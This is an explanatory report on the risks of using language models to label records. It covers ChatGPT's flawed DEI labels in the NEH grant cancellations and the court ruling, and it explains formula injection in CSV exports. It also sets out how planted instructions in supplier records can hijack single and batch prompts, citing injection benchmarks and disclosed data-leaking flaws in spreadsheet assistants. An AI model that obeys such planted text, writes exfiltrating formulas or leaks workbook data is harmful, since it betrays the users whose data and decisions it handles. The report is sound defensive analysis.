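Some of the answers were wrong on almost any definition. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry had influenced city building codes. Its explanation described that influence without linking it to diversity, equity or inclusion. It also answered yes for a project to publish the surviving laws of ancient Rome, explaining that the project would contribute to understanding Roman history and law.

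The wording of the question better explains other cases. Almost any cultural project relates to inclusion in some way, and because the question included the words "at all", even the weakest connection counted. A whaling museum had asked for money to create, among other things, an "inclusive" exhibition, and ChatGPT used that word to justify its yes. It justified another yes, for digitising old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra, by saying that sharing cultural heritage promotes inclusion. If the question had asked whether DEI was the project's main purpose, the same model would probably have flagged far fewer of the same descriptions.

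McMahon speculates that ChatGPT may also have inferred from the repeated requests what Fox wanted to hear and supplied it, but she cites no test of this. The broad question and the missing definition could explain many of the flags on their own.

Many other answers matched what Fox meant by DEI. ChatGPT flagged a grant for a documentary about the Colfax massacre, in which white attackers killed Black Americans after the Civil War, because the event affected Black civil rights. Fox testified that he agreed, since the film focused on a single race. The agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, testified that the grant did not involve DEI. A better model could not have settled the disagreement, because the two officials defined DEI differently and nobody had written down which definition applied.

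### From ChatGPT's answers to the cancellation list

Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations word for word into spreadsheets, under the heading "DEI Rationale", and combined them with the staff ratings. According to ACLS, he marked every grant that staff had considered at risk of promoting DEI or gender ideology as involving DEI, whether the rating was low or high. The merged list also made ChatGPT's answers look as if they came from the same review as the staff ratings.

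McDonald, whose name appeared on the cancellation letters, testified that nobody had told him ChatGPT was used to produce the reasons, and that he did not consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing grants to cancel. When lawyers later showed him some of the reasons, he agreed that several were inadequate. In one, ChatGPT had linked a project to digitise books with movable paper flaps to "inclusivity in digitization efforts", which McDonald said misrepresented the grant.

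He had noticed part of the problem at the time. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that a grant should continue wherever the reason in the spreadsheet made clear that the project had no DEI component, but he acknowledged that the decision was Fox's. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. So the process included a human reviewer who recognised some of the bad labels but could not overturn them.

He was also short of time. On 31 March, Fox had told him that they were "getting pressure from the top" and needed a plan by the next morning. Cavanaugh later testified that no such pressure had come from the White House, and that the message was a tactic to speed things up.

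Fox described ChatGPT's answers as an intermediate step. But McMahon found no evidence that Fox or Cavanaugh had meaningfully checked them, and the government could not name any grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's reason.

### Reconciling the published counts

Reports of the case give several figures that seem to describe the same thing but do not.

| Count | What it refers to |
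|---|---|
| 1,162 | Descriptions that Fox submitted to ChatGPT |
| 1,057 | Cancelled grants that officials had marked as DEI |
| About 1,477 | Grants on the lists for cancellation |
| About 40 | Grants from the Biden years that were spared |

Fortune (2026) gives the first figure as 1,163, but ACLS gives 1,162. The ACLS figure matches the ruling, which places the descriptions in rows 2 to 1,163 of Fox's spreadsheet. Fortune probably used the number of the last row and so counted the heading as a grant.

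The origin of the 1,057 figure is less clear. Fortune reports that ChatGPT flagged 1,057 grants, which would mean it answered yes 91% of the time. A news agency story carried by TribLive attributes the figure to the first spreadsheet that the DOGE team created. McMahon also describes these grants as identified through the DEI review, but her source for the number is the list of cancelled grants, not the spreadsheet of ChatGPT's answers. If the 1,057 include grants that only the agency's staff had flagged, ChatGPT's share of yes answers was lower than 91%.

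Fortune's numbers also do not add up if they all describe the same set of grants. Of 1,163 grants, 1,057 were flagged and 42 were kept, which leaves 64 unaccounted for. The 42 are most likely the grants spared from the whole review, a number McMahon puts at about 40.

Officials listed roughly 420 grants for cancellation without marking them as DEI (1,477 minus 1,057). TribLive reports that Fox and Cavanaugh added hundreds of grants within two weeks of their first list, some as DEI-related and others as "wasteful". Adam Wolfson, the agency's assistant chair for programmes, who watched the process, testified that the pair came to target any grant that did not fit the new administration's priorities.

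Officials listed about 97% of the grants for cancellation, so most might still have been cancelled even if ChatGPT had made no mistakes. This limits how much harm can be blamed on those mistakes. Cavanaugh confirmed that a grant marked as DEI could not go on the list of grants to keep, so a grant wrongly marked as DEI lost any chance of being spared. But being correctly left unmarked gave a grant little protection, because officials also cancelled hundreds of grants without a DEI mark.

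### What the court decided

McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs without a trial, because she found that the essential facts were not in dispute. She held the cancellations unlawful on three grounds:

- **The First Amendment**, which protects freedom of speech. Officials had cancelled grants because they associated them with a disfavoured viewpoint (DEI) or with the previous administration.
- **The equal protection component of the Fifth Amendment.** Officials had used race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation to select grants.
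- **Lack of legal authority** (in legal terms, the cancellations were *ultra vires*). No statute gave DOGE officials the power to choose or cancel the agency's grants.

None of these grounds depends on ChatGPT having been inaccurate or on agencies being barred from using AI. McMahon wrote that "it did not matter whether the characterization was correct", because the DEI label itself marked a grant for cancellation. A model that applied Fox's definition perfectly would have led to the same constitutional violations. She did not decide the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts strike down arbitrary agency decisions, so the ruling leaves open whether that Act allows an agency to rely on unchecked model labels.

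McMahon held the government responsible for ChatGPT's classifications in this case. The government's lawyers had suggested that any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon replied that "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument", and that officials who adopt a model's classifications make them the government's own. Two grants show why this mattered for equal protection. ChatGPT answered yes for discussions about Chinese American veterans and no for a programme in which veterans and others in West Texas would read literature about war. Fox testified that he had done nothing to prevent ChatGPT from discriminating by race.

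The court declared the cancellations void, ordered the government to withdraw the notices, and barred it from cancelling the grants again on the same or similar grounds. It did not order the government to pay the grants. The ruling is by a trial court and does not bind judges in other cases.

In August 2025, ACLS appealed against an earlier order in which McMahon had dismissed some of its claims, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. After the May 2026 judgment, ACLS said it was still pursuing that appeal, which is about closed NEH offices and programmes rather than cancelled grants.

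### Why neither case gives an error rate

Nobody has published a measured error rate for either list. ProPublica and McMahon describe serious, easily recognised mistakes, but they chose these examples to show what went wrong, so the examples prove that the lists contained bad labels but not how common they were. The 1,100 wrong contract values come closest to a count, but they cover only one kind of mistake in one extracted field.

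People could measure precision by labeling a random sample of the flagged records, but to measure sensitivity they would also have to label a sample of the cleared ones. At the VA, reviewers who knew the hospitals could probably have agreed on which contracts were essential. Reviewers at the NEH would first have needed a definition of DEI, since Fox and McDonald disagreed about the same grants.

In both cases, the errors arose from ordinary contracts and grant descriptions, with no sign that anyone had written them to mislead a model. But after Lavingia published his script, contractors asked him how it assessed them and how they could keep their contracts. Wanting to keep those contracts gives them a motive to shape the text a model is given.

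## Formula injection: cell text that a spreadsheet runs

A supplier can interfere with the department's table without influencing the model. Formula injection targets the spreadsheet program, which runs the supplier's text as a formula. Security researchers also call this CSV injection, after the comma-separated values (CSV) files that usually contain the text.

The standard definition of formula injection is *CWE-1236* in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of types of software flaw run by MITRE, a US non-profit. A program has this flaw if it saves users' text in a CSV file without properly neutralising anything that a spreadsheet could interpret as a command. Neutralising text means changing it so that the spreadsheet displays it instead of calculating it.

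By mid-November 2026, *CWE-1236*, a list kept by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, CIRCL, linked 462 published vulnerabilities to this definition. The list counts reports of the flaw, not attacks that use it. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, had recorded no exploitation of two of the newest vulnerabilities, both published that month.

### How text becomes a formula

A CSV file is plain text, with one record per line and commas between the fields. Nothing in it marks a field as a number, a date or a formula, so the program that opens the file determines each field's type. Excel, Apple's Numbers and LibreOffice Calc treat a field that begins with an equals sign as a formula. *CSV Injection*, a page by the security non-profit OWASP, lists five more risky first characters: plus, minus, the at sign, tab and carriage return. Checking only the first character a user typed isn't enough,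 because a comma or quotation mark later in the text can end the field early and start a new cell.

*The Absurdly Underestimated Dangers of CSV Injection* (Mauer, 2017) describes a time-tracking system whose users cannot see one another's entries. An administrator exports all the entries and opens them in a spreadsheet. If one entry contains a formula, the formula runs on the administrator's computer, in a sheet that holds everyone's data.

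The supplier table has the same weakness. Each supplier can write to only one record, but the clerk who opens the file has all 10,000 records. If the department collects descriptions through a public form, the supplier doesn't need a password either. A vulnerability in the database tool NocoDB, one of those on CIRCL's list for November 2026, let people plant formulas this way.

### What a hostile formula can do

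The mildest effect is a changed value. Mauer's example is the harmless text "-2+3", which a spreadsheet may display as 1. If a supplier's turnover field contains a calculation, the cell shows the result, and any total that includes the cell uses that result.

A formula can also send data out, because some spreadsheet functions contact a web address and can include the contents of other cells in the request. In a short post about Mauer's article, Willison (2017) warned that such formulas could silently leak a sheet's data from both Excel and Google Sheets.

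Google Sheets now blocks five functions of this kind until someone with editing rights clicks "Allow access". According to Google's *Learn more about Import functions*, the warning appears only once per sheet, and users can withdraw permission only by restoring an earlier version. A clerk who allowed access months ago to import exchange rates might therefore get no warning about a hostile formula pasted in today. By default, Sheets may contact any address, though administrators on some paid plans can restrict this, according to Google's *Allow only certain external connections for Apps Script and Sheets*.

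At worst, an injected formula can run commands on the reader's computer. The best-known route is Dynamic Data Exchange (DDE), an old Windows technology through which Excel could start another program. Microsoft added controls for DDE in January 2018, stopped Excel from starting programs this way in newer Office 365 versions in August 2019, and extended the block to all supported versions in January 2022. The 2022 update left settings users had already configured unchanged. Microsoft's *Manage DDE and OLE activation security settings in Excel* confirms that the block is still the default, although Excel can still use DDE to connect to programs that are already running.

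Recent advisories often mention command execution without noting that an up-to-date copy of Excel with default settings should largely prevent commands from running through DDE. A November 2026 advisory about the meeting-room booking system MRBS, for example, warns of such commands. OWASP also describes attacks that exploit bugs in the spreadsheet program itself, and these do not depend on the DDE setting. MITRE rates the likelihood of data theft or command execution as low.

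Warnings offer some protection, but less for CSV files than users might expect. Excel normally opens files from the internet in Protected View, a read-only mode with a warning bar, but Microsoft's *What is Protected View?* states that untrusted CSV files open this way only if someone has switched on a separate setting. OWASP adds that people tend to ignore warnings about files downloaded from their own organisation's website. A clerk exporting the supplier table from the department's database has little reason to distrust the file, even though strangers wrote much of its contents.

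### The dispute over responsibility

Google refuses to treat formula injection as a flaw in its products that export CSV files. In *CSV formula injection*, written for people who report security bugs, Google argues that a CSV file is just text and that only some of the programs that open it calculate formulas, so those programs should contain the fix. The makers of DokuWiki, a program for running wikis, took the same position on a 2018 report about their user export. GCVE's *CWE-1236*, another vulnerability list, marks the DokuWiki entry as disputed but still rates it critical.

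The best argument for this side is that the developers of an exporting program can't know how people will use the file. An extra character that protects an Excel user becomes a data error if the file goes into a payment system. Spreadsheet programs also differ in which text they run as a formula, so the developers have to guess at rules that depend on the importing program.

MITRE blames the export feature, as do most of the advisories on the CIRCL and GCVE lists. The strongest reason for this view comes from LibreOffice developer Mike Kaganski, who argued on the office suite's public bug tracker that billions of existing files depend on spreadsheets behaving as they do, and that this was not going to change. If he is right, only the exporter can protect the reader. The exporter is also more likely to know which fields strangers filled in. MITRE says protection inside the spreadsheet program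 is of limited use because it often depends on users opening files safely.

In 2021, the teams behind two health applications responded differently to reports of formula injection. In May, the IT expert Marcus Mengs demonstrated an attack through luca, a German contact-tracing app whose data reached health departments in Excel files. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Vulnerability in contact tracing app Luca*, the attack could have paralysed a department, and Germany's information security office found it plausible. The luca team replied that the attack required a wrongly configured copy of Excel and users who ignored its warnings (luca, 2021). After a similar report, the developers of Hygeia, another program for tracking infectious disease, acknowledged the flaw in their exports and fixed it (NVD, *CVE-2021-41128*).

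The luca case also helped to change LibreOffice. A user who had learned of the problem from it reopened the argument with the developers, some of whom had wanted to leave the behaviour alone. In August 2021, *Add 'Evaluate formulas' option to CSV import and paste* (Rathke, 2021) added a setting that is off by default when users open a CSV file through the import dialog. In the forum thread *quote-equalSign convention gone from Calc 7.3.2.2 on Linux?*, a user who had relied on formulas to keep the leading zeros in numbers complained that the method had stopped working, and ticking the new box solved the problem.

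This outcome weakens the claim that spreadsheet programs cannot change, although LibreOffice has far fewer users than Excel, so a change would upset fewer people. A third proposal would make users responsible. In *Common Format and MIME Type for Comma-Separated Values (CSV) Files*, a proposed update to the description of the format, Shafranovich (2022) advises people who receive the files to filter out the risky characters. Shafranovich last revised the update in 2024, and it has since expired without any formal standing.

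Google is probably right that the most complete fix belongs in the program that opens the file, since one change there covers files from every source. But until Excel makes that change, exporters that do nothing leave their users exposed. The purchasing department is both a user and an exporter, because it opens files containing suppliers' text and then sends the labelled table to another office.

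### Neutralising fields, and what it costs

OWASP recommends putting every exported field in double quotation marks, adding an apostrophe at the front, and doubling any double quotation marks inside it. MITRE suggests adding the apostrophe only to fields that begin with a risky character. It rates this moderately effective, because the apostrophe works in Excel but may not work in other programs.

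Harmless data can also begin with the same characters as a formula. The table compares MITRE's method with doing nothing and with importing the column as text.

| Field | No protection | Apostrophe added on export | Column imported as text |
|---|---|---|---|
| -5000, a loss | A number, which totals include | Text, which totals may leave out | Text, until someone converts it |
| +442079460018, a telephone number | May become an ordinary number and lose its plus sign | Keeps its plus sign, but other programs receive the apostrophe too | Unchanged |
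| -2+3, part of a product code | May appear as 1 | Keeps its characters, with the same extra apostrophe | Unchanged |
| 00417, a supplier number | May lose its zeros | Gets no apostrophe, so may lose its zeros | Unchanged |

Deleting the risky character would be worse than adding an apostrophe, because it would turn the loss of 5,000 into a profit of 5,000 and nobody looking at the sheet would see that anything was missing.

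Some software reduces the problem by taking each value's data type into account. csv-pipe's *Security* describes a setting in a programming library that adds an apostrophe to risky text but never alters numbers or dates. A loss stored as a number is therefore unchanged, but a telephone number stored as text still gets the apostrophe. The setting is off by default, so a developer has to know about the problem to use it.

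Neutralising can also fail because a library has a bug or a developer forgets an export. Versions of csv-safe, a library written for this purpose, missed some special characters until a correction in 2022, according to CIRCL. In 2026, researchers found that attackers could bypass the protective option in another library, json-2-csv, according to Vulners' *CVE-2026-9673*. A development version of Snipe-IT, a program for tracking equipment, neutralised all its CSV exports except one new report, according to GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*.

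Even correct protection may be lost when someone saves the file. In a report to OWASP, *Suggested CSV Injection mitigation does not survive saving and re-opening in Excel*, xxgreg points out that Excel removes some of the protective characters when it saves a CSV file. A clerk could open a safe file, correct a spelling mistake and save it, then send a colleague a file that is no longer safe.

Importing columns as text avoids most of these drawbacks because it changes only how one program reads the file. LibreOffice's *Text Import* explains how to set the type of each column before opening the file. The department could import names, descriptions and telephone numbers as text, and convert the turnover column to numbers after checking that it contains only numbers. However, everyone who opens the file has to remember to import it this way, and a colleague who double-clicks it in Excel may never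 see the import settings.

For a table that people will only read in a spreadsheet, the department can reasonably do both. If another program will also process the data, it is safer to keep an unaltered copy for that program and make a neutralised copy for people.

### What a language model adds

A model can copy a malicious formula into a new column. If the department asks for each supplier's trading name, the model may copy a formula from the name field unchanged. Software that neutralises formulas in the columns suppliers filled in might skip the model's column because its developers assumed the department's own system produced it.

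The model can also create the problem by accident. It may start a written reason with a hyphen, as in a bulleted list, or extract a phone number that starts with a plus sign or a social media handle that starts with an at sign. The spreadsheet will probably show an error or change the value rather than leak data, but the label is still lost or wrong.

The risk depends on the kind of output. A column that can contain only "high-risk" or "not high-risk" is safe from both problems if the program rejects anything else. Free text is more exposed, including extracted names and explanations like those Fox copied into his grant spreadsheets. Checking the suppliers' records before they reach the model doesn't solve this, because the model can move a phrase from the middle of a description to the start of a cell. The department needs to neutralise the finished table, including the columns the model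 wrote. This protects the spreadsheet, but it doesn't protect the model from text that targets it or stop attackers from leading assistants into writing harmful formulas.

Gradio, an open-source tool for building demonstrations of machine-learning models, had a formula injection flaw until version 2.8.11. Its "flagging" feature saved users' input and the model's output in a CSV file on the developer's computer without neutralising either. Anyone using a demonstration with this feature could therefore place a formula in a file that the developer might later open in Excel. OSV's *GHSA-f8xq-q7px-wg8c* (2022), the advisory published that March, rates the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10. Gradio's developers fixed it by escaping the saved data with single quotation marks. NVD's *CVE-2022-24770*, the US government's record of the flaw, classifies it under CWE-1236.

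The advisory warned that Excel would run such commands automatically. The warning was probably too strong for an up-to-date copy, since Microsoft had extended its DDE block to all supported versions two months earlier. The advisory describes a possible attack and does not report an actual one. A more accurate model would not have made the file safer, because Gradio saved the user's own text alongside the model's answer.

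## Prompt injection: record text that a model obeys

Prompt injection means placing text in data so that a model will treat the text as an instruction. Formula injection takes effect when someone opens a file, whereas prompt injection takes effect when the model processes the record, so neutralising fields for the spreadsheet does not prevent prompt injection. A supplier's description can therefore be harmless in Excel and still change the label the model gives that supplier.

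Prompt injection is also harder to filter out than formula injection. A spreadsheet identifies formulas by fixed rules, so an exporting program can check how a field begins and add an apostrophe if needed. Instructions to a model can take countless forms, in any language the model has learned, and no character disables them. Their effect is also less predictable, because a model may follow an instruction in one run and ignore it in the next, while a spreadsheet treats the same formula the same way every time.

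### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

The department's instructions and the supplier's description reach the model as a single stream of text. Software adds markers to show where the system prompt ends and the user prompt begins, but these markers are also text, and the model gives them weight only because of its training. Programmers largely solved a similar problem in databases, where commands could be hidden in data, by sending the command and the data separately, but language models have no separate channel for data.

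The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, according to ShiftMag's *AI agents aren't safe from prompt injection, and spreadsheets prove it* (2026). In 2026, Willison summarized research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell as showing that models cannot use the markers to tell trusted text from untrusted text, and that the style of the text also seems to influence them. Newer models resist most known attacks, so the finding is best understood as showing that resistance cannot be guaranteed.

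The usual way of labelling tables may add to the difficulty. Fang and colleagues describe a setup that puts the instructions in the system prompt and the record in the user prompt. In an ordinary chat, the user prompt contains a person's requests, so a supplier's text appears where the model normally receives requests it should carry out.

### Borderline cases

Suppliers have long written descriptions to make a good impression, and most of these descriptions are not prompt injection. Text counts as prompt injection when it works as an instruction about the task rather than as information about the supplier.

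| Text in a supplier's record | Prompt injection? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A flattering but true history of the firm | No | The model uses it as evidence, as a clerk would |
| A false claim that the firm has no debts | No | It is a lie about the supplier, which outside records could expose |
| A sentence telling the model which label to give | Yes | It is about what the model should do |
| Operating instructions copied from a product manual | Not an attack | The model might still follow them by accident |

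If a supplier writes text in its record telling the model to clear the supplier, that text is prompt injection even if the supplier is safe and the label would be correct. A false statement about the department's own rules is harder to classify, because it is phrased as a fact but works by changing the model's instructions.

Lies and instructions call for different protections. In a ShiftMag demonstration with price offers in Excel files, current Claude models ignored instructions planted in one workbook but accepted a false figure and recommended the most expensive offer. This was one author's experiment and gives no general success rate, but it shows that a model can resist instructions well and still be easy to deceive. A credit report would help against a supplier that lies about its debts, but a filter that looks for commands would not.

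### How far one record can reach

If each request contains one record and the program accepts only "high-risk" or "not high-risk", an attacker can change only the label on its own record. A high-risk supplier may still want nothing more than to be labeled "not high-risk".

This isolation can break down later. If the model also writes a reason for each label, the attacker may be able to influence that text. If the department then asked a model to summarise all the reasons, one prompt would contain text from thousands of separate requests.

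When a prompt contains records for several suppliers, an instruction in one record could clear the others or flag a competitor. Most of the models tested by Pipal and colleagues stayed accurate with at most 100 records per prompt, and at that size each hostile record shares a prompt with 99 others. Records in a batch can also affect one another's labels by accident, but an attacker can choose whether the error clears a supplier or flags it.

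At its widest, an injection can reach everything the model can read and change. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's tests and risks, Anthropic warns that any agent is exposed if it can both read private data and act for the user. An attacker can send the same hostile e-mail to a thousand inboxes without choosing a particular victim, and a supplier could likewise send one hostile description to every department that buys from it.

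Such attacks have worked on commercial products. Willison describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker use planted instructions to access private data and send it out. The security firm Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft has since fixed it.

### The BatchSafeBench experiment

Yue and Yao (2025), in *Efficient but Vulnerable*, measured how easily one hostile query can affect the rest of a batch. They grouped 200 mathematics problems and 200 reading questions into 80 batches of five, and prepared 150 attack instructions with the help of GPT-4o. Fifty told the model to add something to every answer, such as an advertisement. The other 100, half for mathematics and half for reading, told it to change its reasoning or its answers.

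The researchers paired each batch with the 100 instructions that suited it, which produced 8,000 test prompts. In each prompt, they placed the attack in one randomly chosen question. The attack success rate is the share of questions on which the attack worked. GPT-4o judged whether each attack worked, and the researchers checked its judgements by hand.

As a simple defence, Yue and Yao then added an instruction to treat every question independently. In a third round, the attacker added text meant to override the defence. The table gives the average success rates.

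| Model | No defence | Defensive instruction | Attacker tries to override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 46.2% | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.2% | 52.8% | 84.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.8% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75.8% | 55.4% | 67.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.0% | 49.1% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.8% | 57.6% | 61.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (100 prompts only) | 96.8% | 85.7% | 91.5% |

The attacks on reasoning lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 92.0% to 24.6% on the mathematics problems and from 88.7% to 54.5% on the reading questions. Even instructions that only added text lowered accuracy somewhat, mostly when the model had to write something irrelevant before its answer.

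Larger batches gave little protection. When Yue and Yao doubled the batch size to ten, the attack success rate was 91.9% for GPT-4o and 69.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The rate fell by four or five percentage points for the two smallest models. If the rate barely changes, doubling the batch size about doubles the number of wrong answers caused by one hostile record. The attack's position mattered more than batch size, and attacks in the first question worked best. A department that uses batch prompts could shuffle its records so that no supplier can count on a favourable position.

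The models resisted some instructions much better than others. When the attack asked for hateful statements in every answer, its success rate fell to 30.9% for GPT-4o and 10.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models of that generation evidently responded more to offensive content than to one question interfering with the others, so this resistance may not extend to an inoffensive instruction such as marking a supplier as safe.

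None of the models output a warning that a batch contained an attack, even when they ignored the attack. A failed attack would not show up in a table of labels, so the department would not learn that a supplier had tried one.

The second defence used a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal state after it has processed a batch to predict whether the batch contains an attack. Yue and Yao built probes for the two smallest models. The probes were right about 98% and 94% of the time when the attack instructions were ones they had been trained on, and about 93% and 92% of the time when the instructions were unfamiliar.

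If a probe wrongly flagged 8% of clean batches, it would flag about 160 of them in a run of 10,000 suppliers in batches of five. Labelling those 800 suppliers one at a time would cost little. The bigger problem is that a probe requires access to the model's internal values, which companies that sell models over the internet generally do not give to customers.

Yue and Yao also looked for the cause inside Llama 3.2 3B. They replaced internal values in one part of the model at a time and observed how its output changed. A few attention heads, the components that determine which earlier text influences the next word, strongly affected whether the attack worked. These heads responded mostly to the attack instruction. The analysis covered one small model and a small set of instructions, so other models may work differently.

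BatchSafeBench is good evidence that one query can take over a batch, but it is a poor guide to today's success rates because its questions were mathematics and reading exercises rather than table rows, and the models it tested are now old. More capable models tended to be more vulnerable, which Yue and Yao attribute to their following instructions better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already an exception, and developers have since worked directly on resistance to injection.

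### Resistance of newer models

The broadest recent comparison comes from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public competitions to attack AI agents. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe one of these competitions. Their co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and government AI institutes in the United States and Britain. Gray Swan built a benchmark from 1,804 such attacks that worked well across different models. The attacks cover 37 scenarios and try to cause serious harm, such as leaking private data or making an unintended payment.

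Anthropic published the results below in the Fable 5.1 system card. Each figure is the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in the given number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best from another developer | not given | not given | 9.2% |
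| Most other developers' models | not given | not given | 24% to 53% |

Resistance has improved quickly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 33.6% with ten. Resistance also varies widely by model, with attack success rates after 15 attempts ranging from 1% to 53%. Comparisons between developers are imperfect because Anthropic's models ran without their special safeguards against prompt injection, while other companies' models may have had extra protection.

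A benchmark score can become outdated even if the model doesn't change. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a 2.0% attack success rate against Opus 5 after 15 attempts, but the later system card reports 4.8%. Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its reported results, which probably explains most of the increase.

Departments often choose cheaper models for bulk labelling. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that Claude Haiku 5.5, a budget model Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work, is much better than its predecessor at ignoring such commands.

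The evidence on Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, is less clear. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes it as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports similar or better results on every prompt injection test, but also a greater tendency than in previous models to follow malicious instructions in at least some circumstances. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists pasted text in user messages as something developers may need to address. A script that inserts supplier descriptions into the user prompt does much the same thing, so the department should test this set-up before relying on results from other settings.

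Results from one setting often don't carry over to another. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

Developers also measure different things, so Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures cannot be compared directly. VentureBeat, writing about the Opus 4.8 system card, points out that Anthropic reported the share of attacks that succeeded, while OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a robustness score, where higher is better. OpenAI's test covered only known attacks on connectors, the links between a model and outside services.

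### Attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks shows how well a model resists known methods, but real attackers can change their text when it fails. Anthropic warns that fixed benchmarks can give a false sense of security, and it also tests its models against Shade, a Gray Swan program that improves its attacks by trial and error.

An earlier version of Shade succeeded in 2.7% of its attempts against Opus 5 on 40 coding scenarios, while a version with longer and more varied training succeeded in 90.9%. Against Fable 5.1, the stronger version succeeded in 56.9% of attempts and at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic's probes, which check incoming material for planted instructions, cut the share of successful attempts to 12.8%, but Shade still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios.

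These figures overstate the danger from an ordinary supplier. Gray Swan trained Shade on the same scenarios it was tested on and gave it 200 attempts at each. Anthropic argues that real attackers usually do not know how their target has set up the model, and that repeated attempts make them more likely to be caught.

Fable 5.1 itself also did better than its score suggests. When Anthropic's filters detect a possible cybersecurity risk, they pass the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. All the stronger attacker's successes against Fable 5.1 came on requests passed to Opus 4.8, and none came on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly. The overall rate is still the relevant one for a customer, because a department that pays for Fable 5.1 might get some of its labels from Opus 4.8, perhaps for suppliers of security software.

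### A small success rate in a large table

The argument that prompt injection is largely solved rests mostly on results from browser agents, which read and use websites for people. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. Fable 5.1 had the same result in 110 scenarios with Anthropic's strongest safeguards on. These are large improvements, although OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

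Anthropic's probes and the benchmark results may not apply to a labelling script. Anthropic says its probes check tool results, such as a web page that the agent has opened, before the model acts on them. A record that a script pastes into the user prompt is not a tool result, so the probes might not check it. The benchmarks test whether a model will do something plainly harmful, such as deleting data. In the department's task, "not high-risk" is the correct label for most suppliers, so a model trained to refuse dangerous actions may not detect anything unusual about writing it. None of the tests in the Fable 5.1 system card measures this kind of attack.

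Suppose 20 of the 400 high-risk suppliers plant instructions in their records and the department labels one record per request. Without those instructions, the model would catch 18 of the 20. The table shows how many of those 18 it would clear because of the attack, if each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others.

| Attack success rate | Expected number wrongly cleared | Chance of at least one |
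|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 2% |
| 1% | 0.2 | 17% |
| 10% | 1.8 | 85% |
| 50% | 9 | over 99% |

At the lower rates, attacks would do far less damage to the table than accidental errors, since the model already misses 40 high-risk suppliers without any attack. An attack success rate of 1% applies only to records that contain an attack, not to the whole table, and most suppliers will never try one.

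Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success, and a supplier may be able to resubmit its description or send it to many departments. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the chance of a successful attack on Fable 5.1 rose from 0.1% with one attempt to 1.0% with 15. Anthropic's point about the risk of being caught is weaker here, because a department that stores only the labels has no record of failed attempts. ShiftMag adds that a strict output format leaves a model little room to report anything suspicious. A separate field for warnings would allow such reports, although an attacker might influence that field as well.

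Attempts are also unlikely to succeed or fail independently. If each attempt against Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, an attacker would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The measured figure was 63%, so some targets were much harder to break than average and others much easier. If the 20 suppliers all copied the same text, their attacks would tend to succeed or fail together, and the department could not tell from a published average which outcome to expect.

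At the same success rate, attacks do more harm when each one can affect more records. A single success could change every label in a 100-record batch prompt, or the bank details of all 10,000 suppliers in a workbook that the model can edit. Agents that operate a computer through its screen were also the easiest to attack in the Gray Swan benchmark. After 15 attempts, attackers had succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of screen-based cases, 0.3% of coding cases and 0.0% of cases where the model worked through software tools.

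## Spreadsheet assistants: disclosed flaws and ways to limit harm

An assistant inside a workbook exposes the purchasing department to both kinds of injection. It reads cells that suppliers may have written, so hostile text can influence it, and it can write formulas, some of which contact outside servers. A supplier doesn't need to get a working formula into the file, because an ordinary sentence in its description may lead the assistant to write one.

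Adding an apostrophe to suppliers' text doesn't help here, because the assistant writes its formula in another cell. PromptArmor's *AI in Excel and Google Sheets* adds that Microsoft's controls on macros, small programs stored in workbooks, don't apply because the hostile content is only text. PromptArmor, which found three of the five flaws below, sells security monitoring for AI products, so it has a commercial interest in drawing attention to these risks.

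### Five disclosed flaws

| Date | Product | Effect | User approval | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude for Excel | Sends workbook data to an attacker | Required, but the request hid the formula | New warning |
| February 2026 | Ramp Sheets | Sends workbook data to an attacker | Not required | Fixed on 16 March 2026 |
| March 2026 | Excel with Copilot (CVE-2026-26144) | Sends data out | Not required, according to Microsoft | Patched on 10 March 2026 |
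| May 2026 | ChatGPT for Google Sheets | Copies several workbooks to an attacker | Required by the user's settings, but bypassed | Automated reply only, as of 27 May |
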